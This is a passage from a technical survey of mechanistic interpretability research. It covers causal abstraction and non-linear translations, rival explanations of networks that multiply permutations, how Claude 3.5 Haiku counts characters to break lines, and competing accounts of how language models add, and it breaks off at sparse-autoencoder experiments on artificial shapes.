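Researchers usually allow φ to be only a rotation or reflection of the activation space. This fits the linear representation hypothesis, but the theory of causal abstraction doesn't require it, and a curved representation seems to call for something more flexible. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined what happens when φ can be any reversible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task can then be matched perfectly, on interchange interventions, to any network that meets five conditions:

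- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite strings of text are.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would lead to it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one spare coordinate in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

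The proof builds φ layer by layer. If an activation identifies the input, φ can calculate the algorithm's variables from it and write each into its own coordinate, while the spare coordinates preserve the remaining information. After a swap, the reverse translation must produce an activation for the network to continue from. The condition on outputs guarantees that some activation leads to the answer the algorithm predicts, and φ can be built so that the reverse translation produces that one. The network then appears to follow the algorithm, although the translation performs the algorithm's computation.

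The theorem proves that such a translation exists but not that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained translations of increasing complexity. In one task, a small network received four lists of numbers and had to decide whether the first pair matched if and only if the last pair did. With rotations and reflections, the IIA for the expected algorithm dropped in the third layer, which suggests that the algorithm's variables are hard to find there. The drop disappeared with a flexible non-linear translation. The most complex translation reached an IIA above 80 percent even in untrained networks with random weights.

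Another experiment used Pythia, a family of small language models, and sentences that introduce two people and end with one of them giving something to the other. The model has to name the recipient. The candidate algorithm has one variable, the order in which the names appear. A non-linear translation reached an IIA of 100 percent in untrained models of every size, although none of them could do the task. This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task. In the largest model, with 410 million parameters, simpler translations became sufficient as training progressed, and the linear one came close to 100 percent only when the model was fully trained.

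Testing on new data can catch some empty matches. The IIA fell sharply when the test sentences used names that were absent from the sentences used to fit φ, apparently because the translation had captured facts about particular names rather than how the model represents their order. Other fitted translations did work on unseen examples, however, so success on new data is necessary but not sufficient for a real match. An untrained network provides a useful second check, because if a method finds an algorithm there, its result reflects the translation rather than the network.

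A curved description can still be informative. A circle with one angle, fitted to one set of activations and tested on another, is far less flexible than an arbitrary reversible function. But the theorem shows that successful interventions alone don't prove a non-linear description right, so advocates of such a description also have to say how complicated a translation they allowed and why. Sutter and colleagues found no principled limit on that complexity, and call this the non-linear representation dilemma. They advise deciding case by case, using linear translations where there is reason to think the features are linear. Even that restriction would not guarantee a unique explanation, since the placements in the XOR network used its own neurons and no learned translation.

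### Two accounts of how networks multiply permutations

The best-documented dispute of this kind concerns networks that learn to combine permutations. A permutation is a rearrangement of a set of objects. Five objects have 120 permutations, which form the group *S*<sub>5</sub>. Given two permutations *a* and *b*, the network must output the permutation *ab*, which has the same effect as applying *b* and then *a*. The networks have one hidden layer, typically with 128 neurons, and learn to answer all or nearly all of the 14,400 possible questions correctly.

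Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained this with matrices. A representation, in the mathematical sense, assigns each permutation *g* a matrix ρ(*g*) so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining permutations. They proposed that the network looks up ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*), multiplies them to get ρ(*ab*), and scores each possible answer *c* by

$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(ab)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big),$$

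where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and *c*<sup>−1</sup> undoes *c*. The score is highest when *c* equals *ab*.

Chughtai and colleagues had good evidence. In their main network, the scores predicted from two representations accounted for 84.8 percent of the variance in the output. One representation uses 4 × 4 matrices, and the other records only whether a permutation is even or odd. The same two representations accounted for nearly all of the input weights, and the matrices ρ(*ab*) could be recovered from the hidden layer. Removing the hidden-layer directions for the 4 × 4 matrices destroyed the network's performance. Replacing the neurons' activity with the exact matrix entries reduced the remaining error by 70 percent.

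Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) copied this set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. They noticed that most neurons responded in the same way to all permutations within certain large sets. These sets were cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a smaller group within *S*<sub>5</sub> divides the whole group. For example, the 24 permutations that send object 1 to place 5 form a coset.

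A single neuron can check whether *ab* belongs to this coset without multiplying any matrices. One part of its input depends on where *b* sends object 1, and the other depends on which place *a* sends to place 5. If these are the same place, *ab* sends object 1 to place 5, and the two parts cancel. If they differ, the sum is not zero, and the neuron fires if the sum is positive. When the neuron fires, it therefore rules out every permutation in the coset. With enough neurons checking different objects and places, only one answer remains.

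Stander and colleagues tested this account by changing 128 networks and comparing the results with its predictions. Reversing the sign of one part of every neuron's input should prevent the cancellation, while reversing both parts should preserve it. Accuracy fell to zero in the first case and stayed at 100 percent in the second. They also let the neurons respond to negative sums as well as positive ones. This should help if neurons detect whether the sum is zero, and the error fell. They argued that there would be no reason to expect this if the networks multiplied matrices.

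Stander and colleagues also explained why the earlier evidence had looked so convincing. For the 4 × 4 representation, the trace is one less than the number of objects that *ab* and *c* send to the same place. A network that counts shared cosets of the kind described above therefore produces the same pattern of scores as one that multiplies matrices and takes the trace, so no amount of output data could distinguish the two accounts. The accounts differ on the hidden layer, where Stander and colleagues found no sign of matrix multiplication except in the trivial even-or-odd case.

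Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both groups had described real properties of the neurons. The 4 × 4 matrices act on a space of four dimensions, which contains five evenly spaced vectors that the matrices merely rearrange. Each neuron's response to a permutation *x* has the form

$$b^{\top}\rho(x)\,a,$$

where *b* is one of these five vectors and *a* is a fixed direction. This is a weighted sum of matrix entries, as Chughtai and colleagues had found. It can also take at most five values, because ρ(*x*) can only exchange *b* for one of the other vectors, so it is constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues had found. Wu and colleagues proved that a function with both properties must have this form. They also described how the neurons work together, which neither earlier account had done in full.

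Their account also solved the older puzzle of why networks learn one of the two 4 × 4 matrix representations of *S*<sub>5</sub> much more often than the other. The smallest set of vectors that the matrices rearrange has five members for the common representation and ten for the other. A complete mechanism needs a neuron for every pair of vectors, so it needs at least 25 neurons for the common representation and 100 for the other.

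### Judging an explanation by what it can prove

The unified account could still have been incomplete, and the usual interventions were little help in checking. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the coset account could not be true, and the results were in the same direction as before. A successful intervention may therefore be weak support for an explanation, although a failed one can count strongly against it.

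They therefore compared explanations by the accuracy each could guarantee. A computer program takes the network's weights and an explanation, and returns a percentage that the true accuracy cannot be below, even if the explanation is wrong. It works in four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. For each question (*x*, *y*), find a lower limit *m* on the idealised network's margin, which is the score of the correct answer minus the score of the best wrong one.
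3. Find an upper limit *δ* on how much smaller the real network's margin could be.
4. Count the questions for which *m* is greater than *δ*. The real network must answer all of these correctly.

In symbols,

$$\text{accuracy} \;\ge\; \frac{\#\{(x,y) : m(x,y) > \delta(x,y)\}}{|G|^2},$$

where |*G*| is 120 for *S*<sub>5</sub>. Anyone can get a perfect guarantee without understanding the network by trying all 14,400 questions. A good explanation should therefore give a high guarantee with less computation, for example by showing that many questions work in the same way and need only one check between them.

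Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on *S*<sub>5</sub>. Trying every question took 2.2 seconds on average, and their own method took 0.75. Using their account, they could guarantee at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 of the networks, but the guarantee from the coset account was 0 percent for every network. They also could not get a useful guarantee from the matrix account, under which the neurons multiply matrices, because it doesn't specify how they do so.

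Explanations that fit a trained network equally well can lead to different guarantees about its performance. The coset account says that the two parts of a neuron's input cancel when the answer is in a certain coset. Many sets of weights fit this description, including some in which the parts also nearly cancel for many other answers, and a network with those weights would perform badly. Measurements on the trained network don't reveal this problem with the explanation, because the network's actual weights happen to be good ones. A proof that relies on the explanation has to cover all the weights it allows, so a vaguer explanation lowers the performance that can be guaranteed.

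The method also exposed gaps in the winning account. All 100 networks had the properties that both earlier groups described, but for about half of them it guaranteed almost nothing. Many of these did not fit the account because the direction *a* was not the same for all the neurons that had to work together, or because neurons for some of the pairs were missing. Someone who checked only the individual neurons would have thought that all 100 networks worked in the same way.

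A guarantee of zero is weaker evidence against an explanation than a high guarantee is for one. Turning an informal explanation into a program requires judgement, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have made unnecessarily pessimistic assumptions for the coset account. They also wrote the programs for their own explanation and its rival. The guarantee covers only accuracy on the 14,400 real questions, so a developer could not use it to predict what the network does when it is steered to an activation that no question produces.

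### All subsets of twelve neurons

Language models are far too large to search completely, but it is possible to test every subset of a small group of their neurons. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) followed up on a demonstration in Cammarata's essay in which removing a group of neurons changed a model's answer. Yavuz chose groups of 12 neurons in models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters and tested all 4,096 subsets of each group.

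One experiment used questions with two possible answers, such as whether Paris or Stockholm is the capital of a country. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 27 percent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The selected neurons' individual effects added up almost exactly to the effect of the group, and the group had similar effects on rephrased and new questions. By the usual standards, these neurons appear to help the model recall capitals.

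Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals, and the answers barely changed. The activations were nearly the same for every question, with a typical size of about 2.5 and a typical variation of only 0.12. The model's answers depended on these neurons being on, but there was no sign that the neurons carried information about any particular capital. A developer who deleted them, believing they stored the model's knowledge of capitals, would remove something more general, with unknown side effects. Comparing the neurons with random ones could not have revealed this.

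Another experiment used questions that require two facts, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The answer is Scar, and the intermediate step is Simba. Yavuz copied the activations of 12 neurons from a run on the question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" into a run on the full question. For most questions of this type, the model then preferred the intermediate step as its answer. Copying the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

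Changing the answer rarely required the whole group. In the *Lion King* example, the smallest subset that changed the answer had four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, seven in Gemma-3-1B and eight in Llama-3.2-1B. For some questions, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer alone. This was true of 3 of the 10 questions for which the full group worked in Qwen, 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma. A monitor that watched only one of these subsets could miss a change made through the other.

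This may be partly because some answers are easy to change. Separate subsets existed for 13 of the 15 questions on which the model only slightly favored the correct answer, but for only 4 of the 13 on which it favored that answer more strongly. Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the data, so this pattern needs confirmation. Copying activations from an unrelated two-step question also weakened the correct answer considerably, which means part of the effect was general disruption. All the counts depend on which 12 neurons Yavuz selected, so they are weak evidence of how many such subsets the whole model contains.

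### From small networks to large ones

The XOR network is a counterexample to the rule that perfect accuracy and a perfect IIA guarantee a unique explanation, and it remains one however large models become. Anyone who relies on these tests in a language model needs another reason to think that the explanation they found is the only one.

Small networks can't show how common the problem is in large ones, and the available evidence is mixed. When Méloux and colleagues increased the width of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations in the circuit-first search rose from 38 to 910,000. But when they trained networks of a fixed size on several logical functions at once, the number fell as they added functions, up to about four. A language model is much larger than these networks, but it also has to compute far more with its neurons. XOR is also an extreme case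 because an explanation has to fit only four possible inputs.

They also trained a network with two layers of 128 neurons, followed by much smaller layers, to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. The small final part alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked perfectly. They could not search the rest, but if it contains even one working circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209. Yavuz cites work by Chen and colleagues (2026) that found structurally different circuits for the same task in large language models, each sparse and faithful to the model's behaviour. This suggests that the problem persists in larger models, although nobody can count all the alternatives in a large language model.

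The proof-based comparison is harder to apply to language models. It worked for permutations because mathematicians already had a complete theory of the task and the correct answer to every question was known. Even then, the best account covered only about half of the networks. No comparable theory exists for flattery or deception, and a language model has too many possible inputs to check. Researchers can still use the easier practice of testing an explanation against things that should make it fail, such as an untrained network or activations from a similar question.

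## Counting and adding in language models

Most of the evidence about large language models comes from case studies, in which researchers trace one narrow skill from input to output. The clearest case of one mechanism with two descriptions is how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to break a line, which Gurnee and colleagues first reported in October 2025.

### When to break a line

Source code, old emails and court rulings often have lines of a fixed maximum width. A model that continues such a text has to predict where each line ends. This is difficult because the input is a list of tokens that doesn't include their lengths or the line width.

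In the main example, lines hold at most 50 characters and the current one reads "element with atomic number 13, also called". This uses 42 characters, leaving eight. The next word, "aluminum", needs nine including the space before it, so the model should start a new line. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits. For larger tests, Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. Claude 3.5 Haiku adapted to every width, usually by the third line.

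### The count as a set of features

The researchers started with a dictionary of 10 million features from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE. They then drew an attribution graph, a diagram of how the features active on one prompt raise or lower each other. For the aluminum prompt, it shows these steps:

1. Features for the lengths of individual tokens combine into features for the character count, which is the number of characters since the last line break. At each line break, other features record the width of the line that has just ended.
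2. Character count and line width together activate features for the number of characters remaining.
3. Those features combine with features for the planned next word, and activate a feature that predicts a line break if the word is too long. Other features suppress the line break if the word just fits.

Ten features cover character counts up to 150, each active over a range that gets wider as the count rises. At most counts two features are active, and their relative strengths indicate the position between them. At the word "called", for instance, one feature covering about 35 to 55 characters was active along with another covering about 45 to 65. Dictionaries of different sizes produced features with very similar ranges, so this division of the count is not specific to one dictionary. However, some features for the same range also depend on the width of the line.

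### The count as a curve

For the second description, the researchers averaged the model's activations at each of the 150 counts. These averages trace the twisting curve, whose six dimensions capture 95 percent of their variance. When they rebuilt the activations from the ten features alone, the researchers got nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near the feature directions.

The model's count is approximate. A linear probe can read it almost perfectly, but probes trained to pick the exact count were typically off by about 5 characters. The way the model computes the count helps explain this. Five attention heads in the first layer each roughly estimate the count from the number of tokens since the last line break and an average token length of about four characters, then correct the estimate if the tokens are unusually long or short. Heads in the next layer refine the sum. Each first-layer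 head contributes a nearly straight line, and the curve appears only when their outputs are added.

The geometric description is most useful for explaining how the model compares the character count with the line width. An attention head multiplies the current activation by one matrix to get a query, multiplies earlier activations by another to get keys, and attends to the tokens whose keys best match the query. Character count and line width lie on separate curves that are barely aligned, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The matrices of a "boundary head" rotate one curve onto the other, so that a count of *i* lines up almost perfectly with a line width slightly larger than *i*. The head therefore attends strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full, whatever the line width.

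This comparison would not work if the count lay on a straight line. A linear operation can only stretch or shift a single number, so comparing count and width would amount to multiplying them, and the result would keep growing instead of peaking near the end of the line of text. Even with the count on a curve, one head is not enough, since one of the boundary heads gives similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters remaining. The model therefore combines several heads that peak at different distances from the end.

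To decide whether to end the line, the model represents the characters remaining, *i*, and the length of the next word, *j*, in nearly perpendicular subspaces. It can then add the two without losing either, and a flat boundary separates the cases where the word fits (*i* − *j* ≥ 0) from those where it doesn't. The researchers fitted such a boundary to averages. On real text, it achieved an AUC of 0.91, meaning that it ranked a place where the line should end above one where it should not 91 percent of the time.

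### Interventions and illusions

To check that the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues removed the subspace that contains it from an early layer. Predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. They then changed the count in the aluminum prompt. In three adjacent early layers, they subtracted the average activation for 42 characters and added the average for another count. Editing only the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model predicted a line break.

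These results show that the subspace matters, but they don't favour the curve over the features, because replacing the average for 42 with the average for 30 should work equally well even if the counts are 150 separate points. The boundary heads are better evidence for the geometry, because one rotation lines up every count with the right width. Features can also describe this operation, but only with a large table of weights between count features and width features.

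The researchers also used their understanding of the heads to build what they call a visual illusion. Some heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attend to "@@", which marks positions in a common format for listing code changes. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt, without changing the length of the line, disrupted the prediction of a line break. To test whether any odd string would do this, they tried 180 pairs of characters. Most reduced the probability of a line break somewhat from 0.79 but left it as the top prediction. A few reduced it drastically, and most of these were also code symbols or delimiters. The size of the reduction was correlated with how much the pair drew the counting heads' attention away from the previous line break.

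The illusion supports the account of the heads. But the ten features and the curve both came from ordinary prose, and a researcher could not have learned from either description that "@@" could disturb the count. The researchers discovered this by looking at what the same heads do in other kinds of text.

### Duality and the complexity tax

Gurnee and colleagues think that the list of features and the curve can each capture the count completely, apart from reconstruction error, but that the curve is more convenient. The list breaks the computation into many pieces with many interactions, so someone who stops there has an accurate but needlessly complicated understanding, a burden called the "complexity tax." The curve reduces this tax, though its simplicity is not in itself evidence that the model works that way.

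The researchers needed the features before they could fit the curve. Their first attempt used only probes and patching, and it failed because, in their words, "we did not understand what we were looking for". They had trained probes on a mixture of character count and line width, and had not expected the model to store the width only at line breaks. The features showed them which quantities to look for. Fitting a curve also requires a known quantity, such as a count. They had no geometric account of the part of the task that involves meaning, choosing the word "aluminum", and relied on features alone for it.

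### Changing or monitoring the count

We can infer from the paper's results how each description would guide a developer, though the paper doesn't make this comparison itself. Suppose a developer wants the model to behave as if the line had 30 characters instead of 42. Someone working from the list of features would turn down the two active ones and turn up one that covers 30, which would move the count into roughly the right range. Reaching 30 exactly would require the right balance between neighbouring features, and turning one up too far could push the activation off-manifold. Someone working from the curve would move the activation to the average for 30, which is the change the researchers tested. Either way, the developer would have to adjust more than one token. The researchers also changed the count at the word before "called" to keep the two counts consistent.

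For monitoring, an alarm on one feature takes little compute, but the feature covers about 20 characters, so the alarm can't distinguish a count of 40 from one of 50. Finding the nearest point on the curve gives a number, but it is typically off by about five. If the aim is to predict a line break, either monitor would work better if it tracked the characters remaining, since the count alone doesn't show how full the line is. Neither would be a safe way to measure the text itself, because after an "@@" both would probably give the model's mistaken estimate of the length.

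### Replications and other ordered quantities

Anthropic's models are closed, so outsiders can't repeat the study on Claude. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same mechanism in open models, using 1,000 documents wrapped at 150 characters. Most of the recent models predicted line breaks well, with 78 percent accuracy for Gemma-2-9B and 63 percent for Qwen3-8B, but the GPT-2 models reached only 12 to 20 percent. Pythia-410m reached 64 percent despite being much smaller than the largest GPT-2, so size doesn't explain the difference. T-Tech suggests that the training data matter more.

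The count traced a smooth curve in the models that did well. In Llama-3.1-8B, a linear probe reached an R² of 0.79, and three dimensions captured 97 percent of the variance among the averages. In GPT-2 the figures were 0.36 and 79 percent. The signal was strongest in layers 3 to 18, depending on the model, whereas in Claude it was strongest in the first two layers. SAE features in Llama and Gemma were active over limited ranges that together covered the line, and they reproduced the curve closely. The automatic labels for these features often left out their role in counting, so a developer who chose which features to monitor by their labels could have overlooked them.

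This replication supports the curve and the features but not the rest of the mechanism. Every document had the same line width, so the number of characters remaining was always 150 minus the character count, and a probe for one would also detect the other. T-Tech measured correlations without changing any activations, so it did not test whether the open models rotate one curve onto another.

Results for other ordered quantities are more mixed. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) examines bracket depth, code indentation, positions in tables and the size of numbers in two Gemma models and one Qwen model. The table shows how many dimensions captured 90 percent of the variance among the averages.

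| Quantity | Dimensions | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 1 | Ordered, with depth 0 far from the rest |
| Table column | 1 | Ordered |
| Indentation | 2–3 | Actively built up by attention heads |
| Table row | 1–4, depending on the model | Actively built up by attention heads |
| Size of a number | 4–5 | No clear order |

Bassi and Tomar read the first two rows as a replication of the counting curve. That seems generous, because averages that fit in one dimension lie almost on a straight line, whereas Claude's character counts needed six dimensions. The bracket result is especially weak. In one Gemma model, the averages for depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical, so the single dimension may mainly show whether the text is inside any bracket. Probes for bracket depth also scored at least 99 percent on their training data but only 53 to 57 percent on new data.

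The curve does not appear for the size of numbers, measured as the number of digits. A probe could still recover some information about size, and some SAE features preferred particular sizes, but none of the top 20 rose or fell steadily with size. Bassi and Tomar propose that clean geometry appears when the model can tell the quantity from the token itself, as with a bracket, and breaks down when the quantity depends on meaning. Four tasks are too few to establish this, and character counting, which requires information from many tokens, is a counterexample to a simple version of it. Bassi and Tomar found that their interventions reduced probe accuracy, but did not test whether the models' answers changed.

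A straight line is sometimes enough to describe how a language model represents order. *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026) tested whether pretrained models place ordered words along a line, and reports the tightest ordering for adjectives of size, with words such as "gigantic" at one end. A team that expected a curve for every ordered quantity would therefore often be wrong.

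### Four accounts of addition

One team proposed both descriptions of the line-break mechanism and considers them compatible. Different teams have proposed four accounts of addition, which partly conflict.

**A bag of heuristics.** In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) concluded that models use neither a general algorithm nor memorised answers. They found neurons that each follow a simple rule. For "226 − 68", for example, one neuron is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the score of every number in that range. Many such increases together make 158 the top answer. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer were enough for most of the model's arithmetic, and the researchers could assign 91 percent of them to a type of rule. When they switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on questions that fitted the rule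 fell by an average of 29 points from 95 percent, while accuracy on other questions fell less. The researchers acknowledge that the rules were ones people could recognise, and they counted a neuron as following a rule if the overlap between its activity and the rule exceeded 60 percent. The same activity might therefore fit a different description.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimates that the sum is near 92. Another group looks up the last digit, with a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" activating one for "ends in 5". Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school, which involves carrying the one.

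**A helix.** Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, fitted the activation for a number *a* with the formula

$$\mathrm{helix}(a) = C\,B(a)^{\top}, \qquad B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \ldots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right],$$

where *C* is a fitted matrix and the periods *T* are 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each period is like a dial. On the dial with period 10, 36 points to 6 and 59 points to 9, and turning one by the other gives 5, the last digit of the sum. On the dial with period 100, the same operation gives 95. Adding by turning dials in this way is known as the Clock algorithm.

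The researchers tested the formula on GPT-J by replacing the activation for a number with its fitted version. This raised the correct answer's score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation and 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect. A straight line fitted GPT-J's numbers with an R² of 0.997 but was not precise enough for addition. Adding numbers along it gave the right answer less than 20 percent of the time for sums up to 100, while the model itself scored over 80 percent. The researchers could not find how the MLPs turn two helices into the helix for the sum, which is the central step and the main gap in their account.

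**A shared addition module.** In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?". The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February in later layers. It does not move six steps around a circle, even though months, like weekdays, form a circle in its activations. It uses the same addition mechanism for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

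The evidence for this comes mainly from swaps between tasks. When the researchers copied the relevant subspace from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied it from months into ordinary sums, the model produced the predicted number in over 60 percent of cases, if answers that were 100 too high are counted. It never answered with a month. Sums of 9 and 21 also produced different numbers, although both correspond to September and would share one position on a circle of twelve months.

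The model's addition depends heavily on 28 MLP neurons in one layer. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 percent, while removing all the other MLP neurons in that layer left it at 86 percent. The researchers could also change the model's answers by setting the dials to a new sum, but only after making the dials' signal ten times its usual size, which suggests that the model also relies on something else.

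These results change how we should interpret Engels and colleagues' experiments on weekday circles, which showed that moving a day's position on its circle changes the model's answer. Feucht and colleagues also found the circle at the name of the day, and again near the end, where the model prepares its answer. They could not reliably find it where the model combines the day with the number of days to add. The circle apparently stores the input and the output, while the model does the sum elsewhere.

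### Which questions a model gets wrong

A correct description of a mechanism should help people predict the mechanism's failures. The table lists the mistakes to expect under each account and includes two more familiar methods for comparison. Several entries are inferences, because not every account came with predictions about errors.

| Method | Expected mistakes |
|---|---|
| Bag of heuristics | Questions where the active neurons give the right answer too little support, with no simple rule for which these are |
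| Rough sum and last digit | Right last digit, wrong tens |
| Helix | Answers off by 10, which look the same on the dials for 2, 5 and 10 |
| Addition, then conversion to a month | Questions where the sum goes past 12 |
| Moving around the circle of months | No extra mistakes when passing December |
| Carrying, as taught in school | Sums whose last digits add up to 10 or more |

The clearest result is on calendar questions, where Llama-3.1-8B answered every month question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55 percent when it was more than 12. For hours, accuracy fell from 100 to 61 percent. Larger numbers could explain some of this drop, since questions that pass December tend to involve adding more months. But the totals that Feucht and colleagues report imply that the model got only about two thirds of the questions that pass December right even when it had to add no more than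 12. This is hard to explain if the model simply moves around a circle. The model seems to go wrong mainly at the conversion step. When the researchers copied the internal state from questions it had got wrong into ordinary sums, the model produced the correct sum 63 percent of the time.

Kantamneni and Tegmark examined GPT-J's errors on ordinary addition. Of its wrong numerical answers, 46 percent were 10 too low and 28 percent were 10 too high. Answers that were 10 too low were no more common when the last digits added up to 10 or more, which is evidence against a failure to carry. The researchers concluded that the problem lay in reading the answer from the helix. The errors fit the helix account, but they fit a rough sum with an exact last digit equally well, so they don't support one account over the other.

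The heuristics account was less useful for predicting errors. The questions the model got wrong had more applicable neurons on average than those it got right. Nikankin and colleagues had first guessed the opposite, that the model fails when too few rules apply to a question. The neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support on the failed questions, but researchers can measure that only by running the model, so it would not help them choose difficult test questions in advance.

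### Whether the accounts conflict

Much of the disagreement is about how to describe the same neurons. A neuron that is active when the result is even can count as a heuristic or as part of the dial with period 2. One that responds to results between 150 and 180 can count as another heuristic or as part of a slowly varying signal for size. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) suggests something similar about digits. In a small qualitative study, neurons that followed a rule about even results belonged to the circuit for the last digit, and those with a rule about results in the 900s belonged to the circuit for hundreds. The heuristics may therefore be pieces of a larger procedure, though this is hard to recognise by looking at one neuron at a time.

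The 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B show how this could work. They fall into groups by period, and each neuron adds its own arrow to the dial for that period. No single arrow gives the answer, but their sum points to it. Many of the neurons also multiply a reading of one number by a reading of the other. This may help with the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find, because the formula for adding angles requires such products:

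$$\cos(a+b) = \cos a\cos b - \sin a\sin b.$$

Nikankin and colleagues would object that such periodic features are only part of the mechanism, and that the model uses many other rules. This is a real disagreement about how much the dials explain, and the answer may vary between models. The helix fitted the last step of addition less well in Llama-3.1-8B than in GPT-J, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses modified algorithms. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found that models with similar representations of numbers can differ fundamentally in how those representations function. A correct account of one model is therefore weak evidence about another, even if both have the same helix.

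The two explanations of month arithmetic, moving around a circle and adding in base 10, conflict because they predict different mistakes and different results from swaps. The experiments favour base-10 addition in Llama-3.1-8B. A developer who relied on the circle explanation would probably try to correct the model's calendar mistakes by adjusting the circle at the name of the month, but the fault seems to lie in a later step. Deleting the 28 neurons to remove a skill with dates would also damage ordinary addition.

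The choice of description has affected advice about training. Nikankin and colleagues concluded that better arithmetic may require fundamental changes to training and model design, and that adjustments such as steering may not be enough. Researchers who describe the mechanism as dials have tried to improve the dials directly. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), training on month questions and training that targeted the geometry itself both sharpened the existing base-10 dials without sharpening one for 12.

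## What autoencoders and neurons show of a curved structure

In the studies of addition, a neuron could look like a separate rule when examined alone and like part of a dial when grouped with others. The features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) raise the same difficulty on a larger scale, because an SAE can describe a curve only with straight directions. How it describes the curve depends partly on settings the analyst chooses, such as the dictionary size and the number of features that can be active at once.

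### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues start from a simple model of activations. They assume that each activation is a sum of points, one from each of the few manifolds that matter for the current token:

$$x = \sum_{i \in A} m_i.$$

A sentence about a hot day in 1987 might contribute one point on a temperature manifold and another on a manifold of years. If every manifold is a straight ray, the model reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. Bhalla and colleagues use the model to define what it would mean for an SAE to represent a manifold, and they don't claim that networks work this way.

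In subspace capture, a small fixed group of features is enough to rebuild every point on the manifold. If the manifold lies in a flat subspace of *k* dimensions, the group *S* may have at most *k* features, and

$$\Big\|x - \sum_{i \in S} z_i(x)\,D_i\Big\| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every point } x \text{ on the manifold.}$$

The values of these features then work as coordinates, much as latitude and longitude do on a map.

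Otherwise the SAE tiles the manifold, which it can do in two ways. In shattering, each feature covers its own patch, and moving along the manifold switches one feature off and the next one on. A longer curve needs more features, even if it has no more dimensions. In dilution, several features are active at every point, and the active group changes gradually along the manifold. The total number of features is often about ten times the number of dimensions.

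| | Features for the whole manifold | Active at one point | Pattern of activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | As many as the subspace has dimensions | All of them | Together |
| Shattering | Many, depending on the manifold's size | One or very few | Mostly one at a time |
| Dilution | Many | Several | Together with some, never with others |

All three can rebuild the activations accurately, so reconstruction error doesn't reveal which of them has occurred. Bhalla and colleagues also proved a theorem about when capture must occur. It has four conditions:

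- The manifold lies in a flat subspace of *k* dimensions.
- The dictionary contains *k* features that together span exactly this subspace.
- No two features in the dictionary point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between any two must be below 1/(2*k* − 1), ignoring its sign.
- The SAE rebuilds every point on the manifold with an error of at most λ.

Under these conditions, those *k* features alone can rebuild the manifold with an error proportional to λ. The third condition is strict. The cosine must be below 1/3 for a circle, which spans two dimensions, and below 1/11 for a six-dimensional curve like the one for character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The seven features in the numerical weekday example don't meet this condition, since neighbouring days have a cosine of 0.62.

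The theorem is a weak guide to what trained SAEs do. It assumes that the right features are in the dictionary, and it replaces the SAE's encoder with an idealised procedure that selects features one at a time. That procedure can give a feature a negative weight, whereas a feature in an ordinary SAE is either off or positive. Two features with positive weights can reach only the wedge between their directions, so covering a circle around the origin takes at least three. Training also pushes towards tiling, because an SAE with spare features can often activate fewer at a time if each covers its own stretch of the curve.

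### Shapes with known answers

To see what SAEs do in practice, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial activations from 48 shapes they had chosen, including circles, spheres, doughnuts, spirals and Möbius strips. They placed each shape in its own random subspace of a 128-dimensional space and made each activation by adding together points from a few shapes. They then trained SAEs with 512 features on two million of these activations. Each SAE had a fixed number of active features, between 3 and 25.

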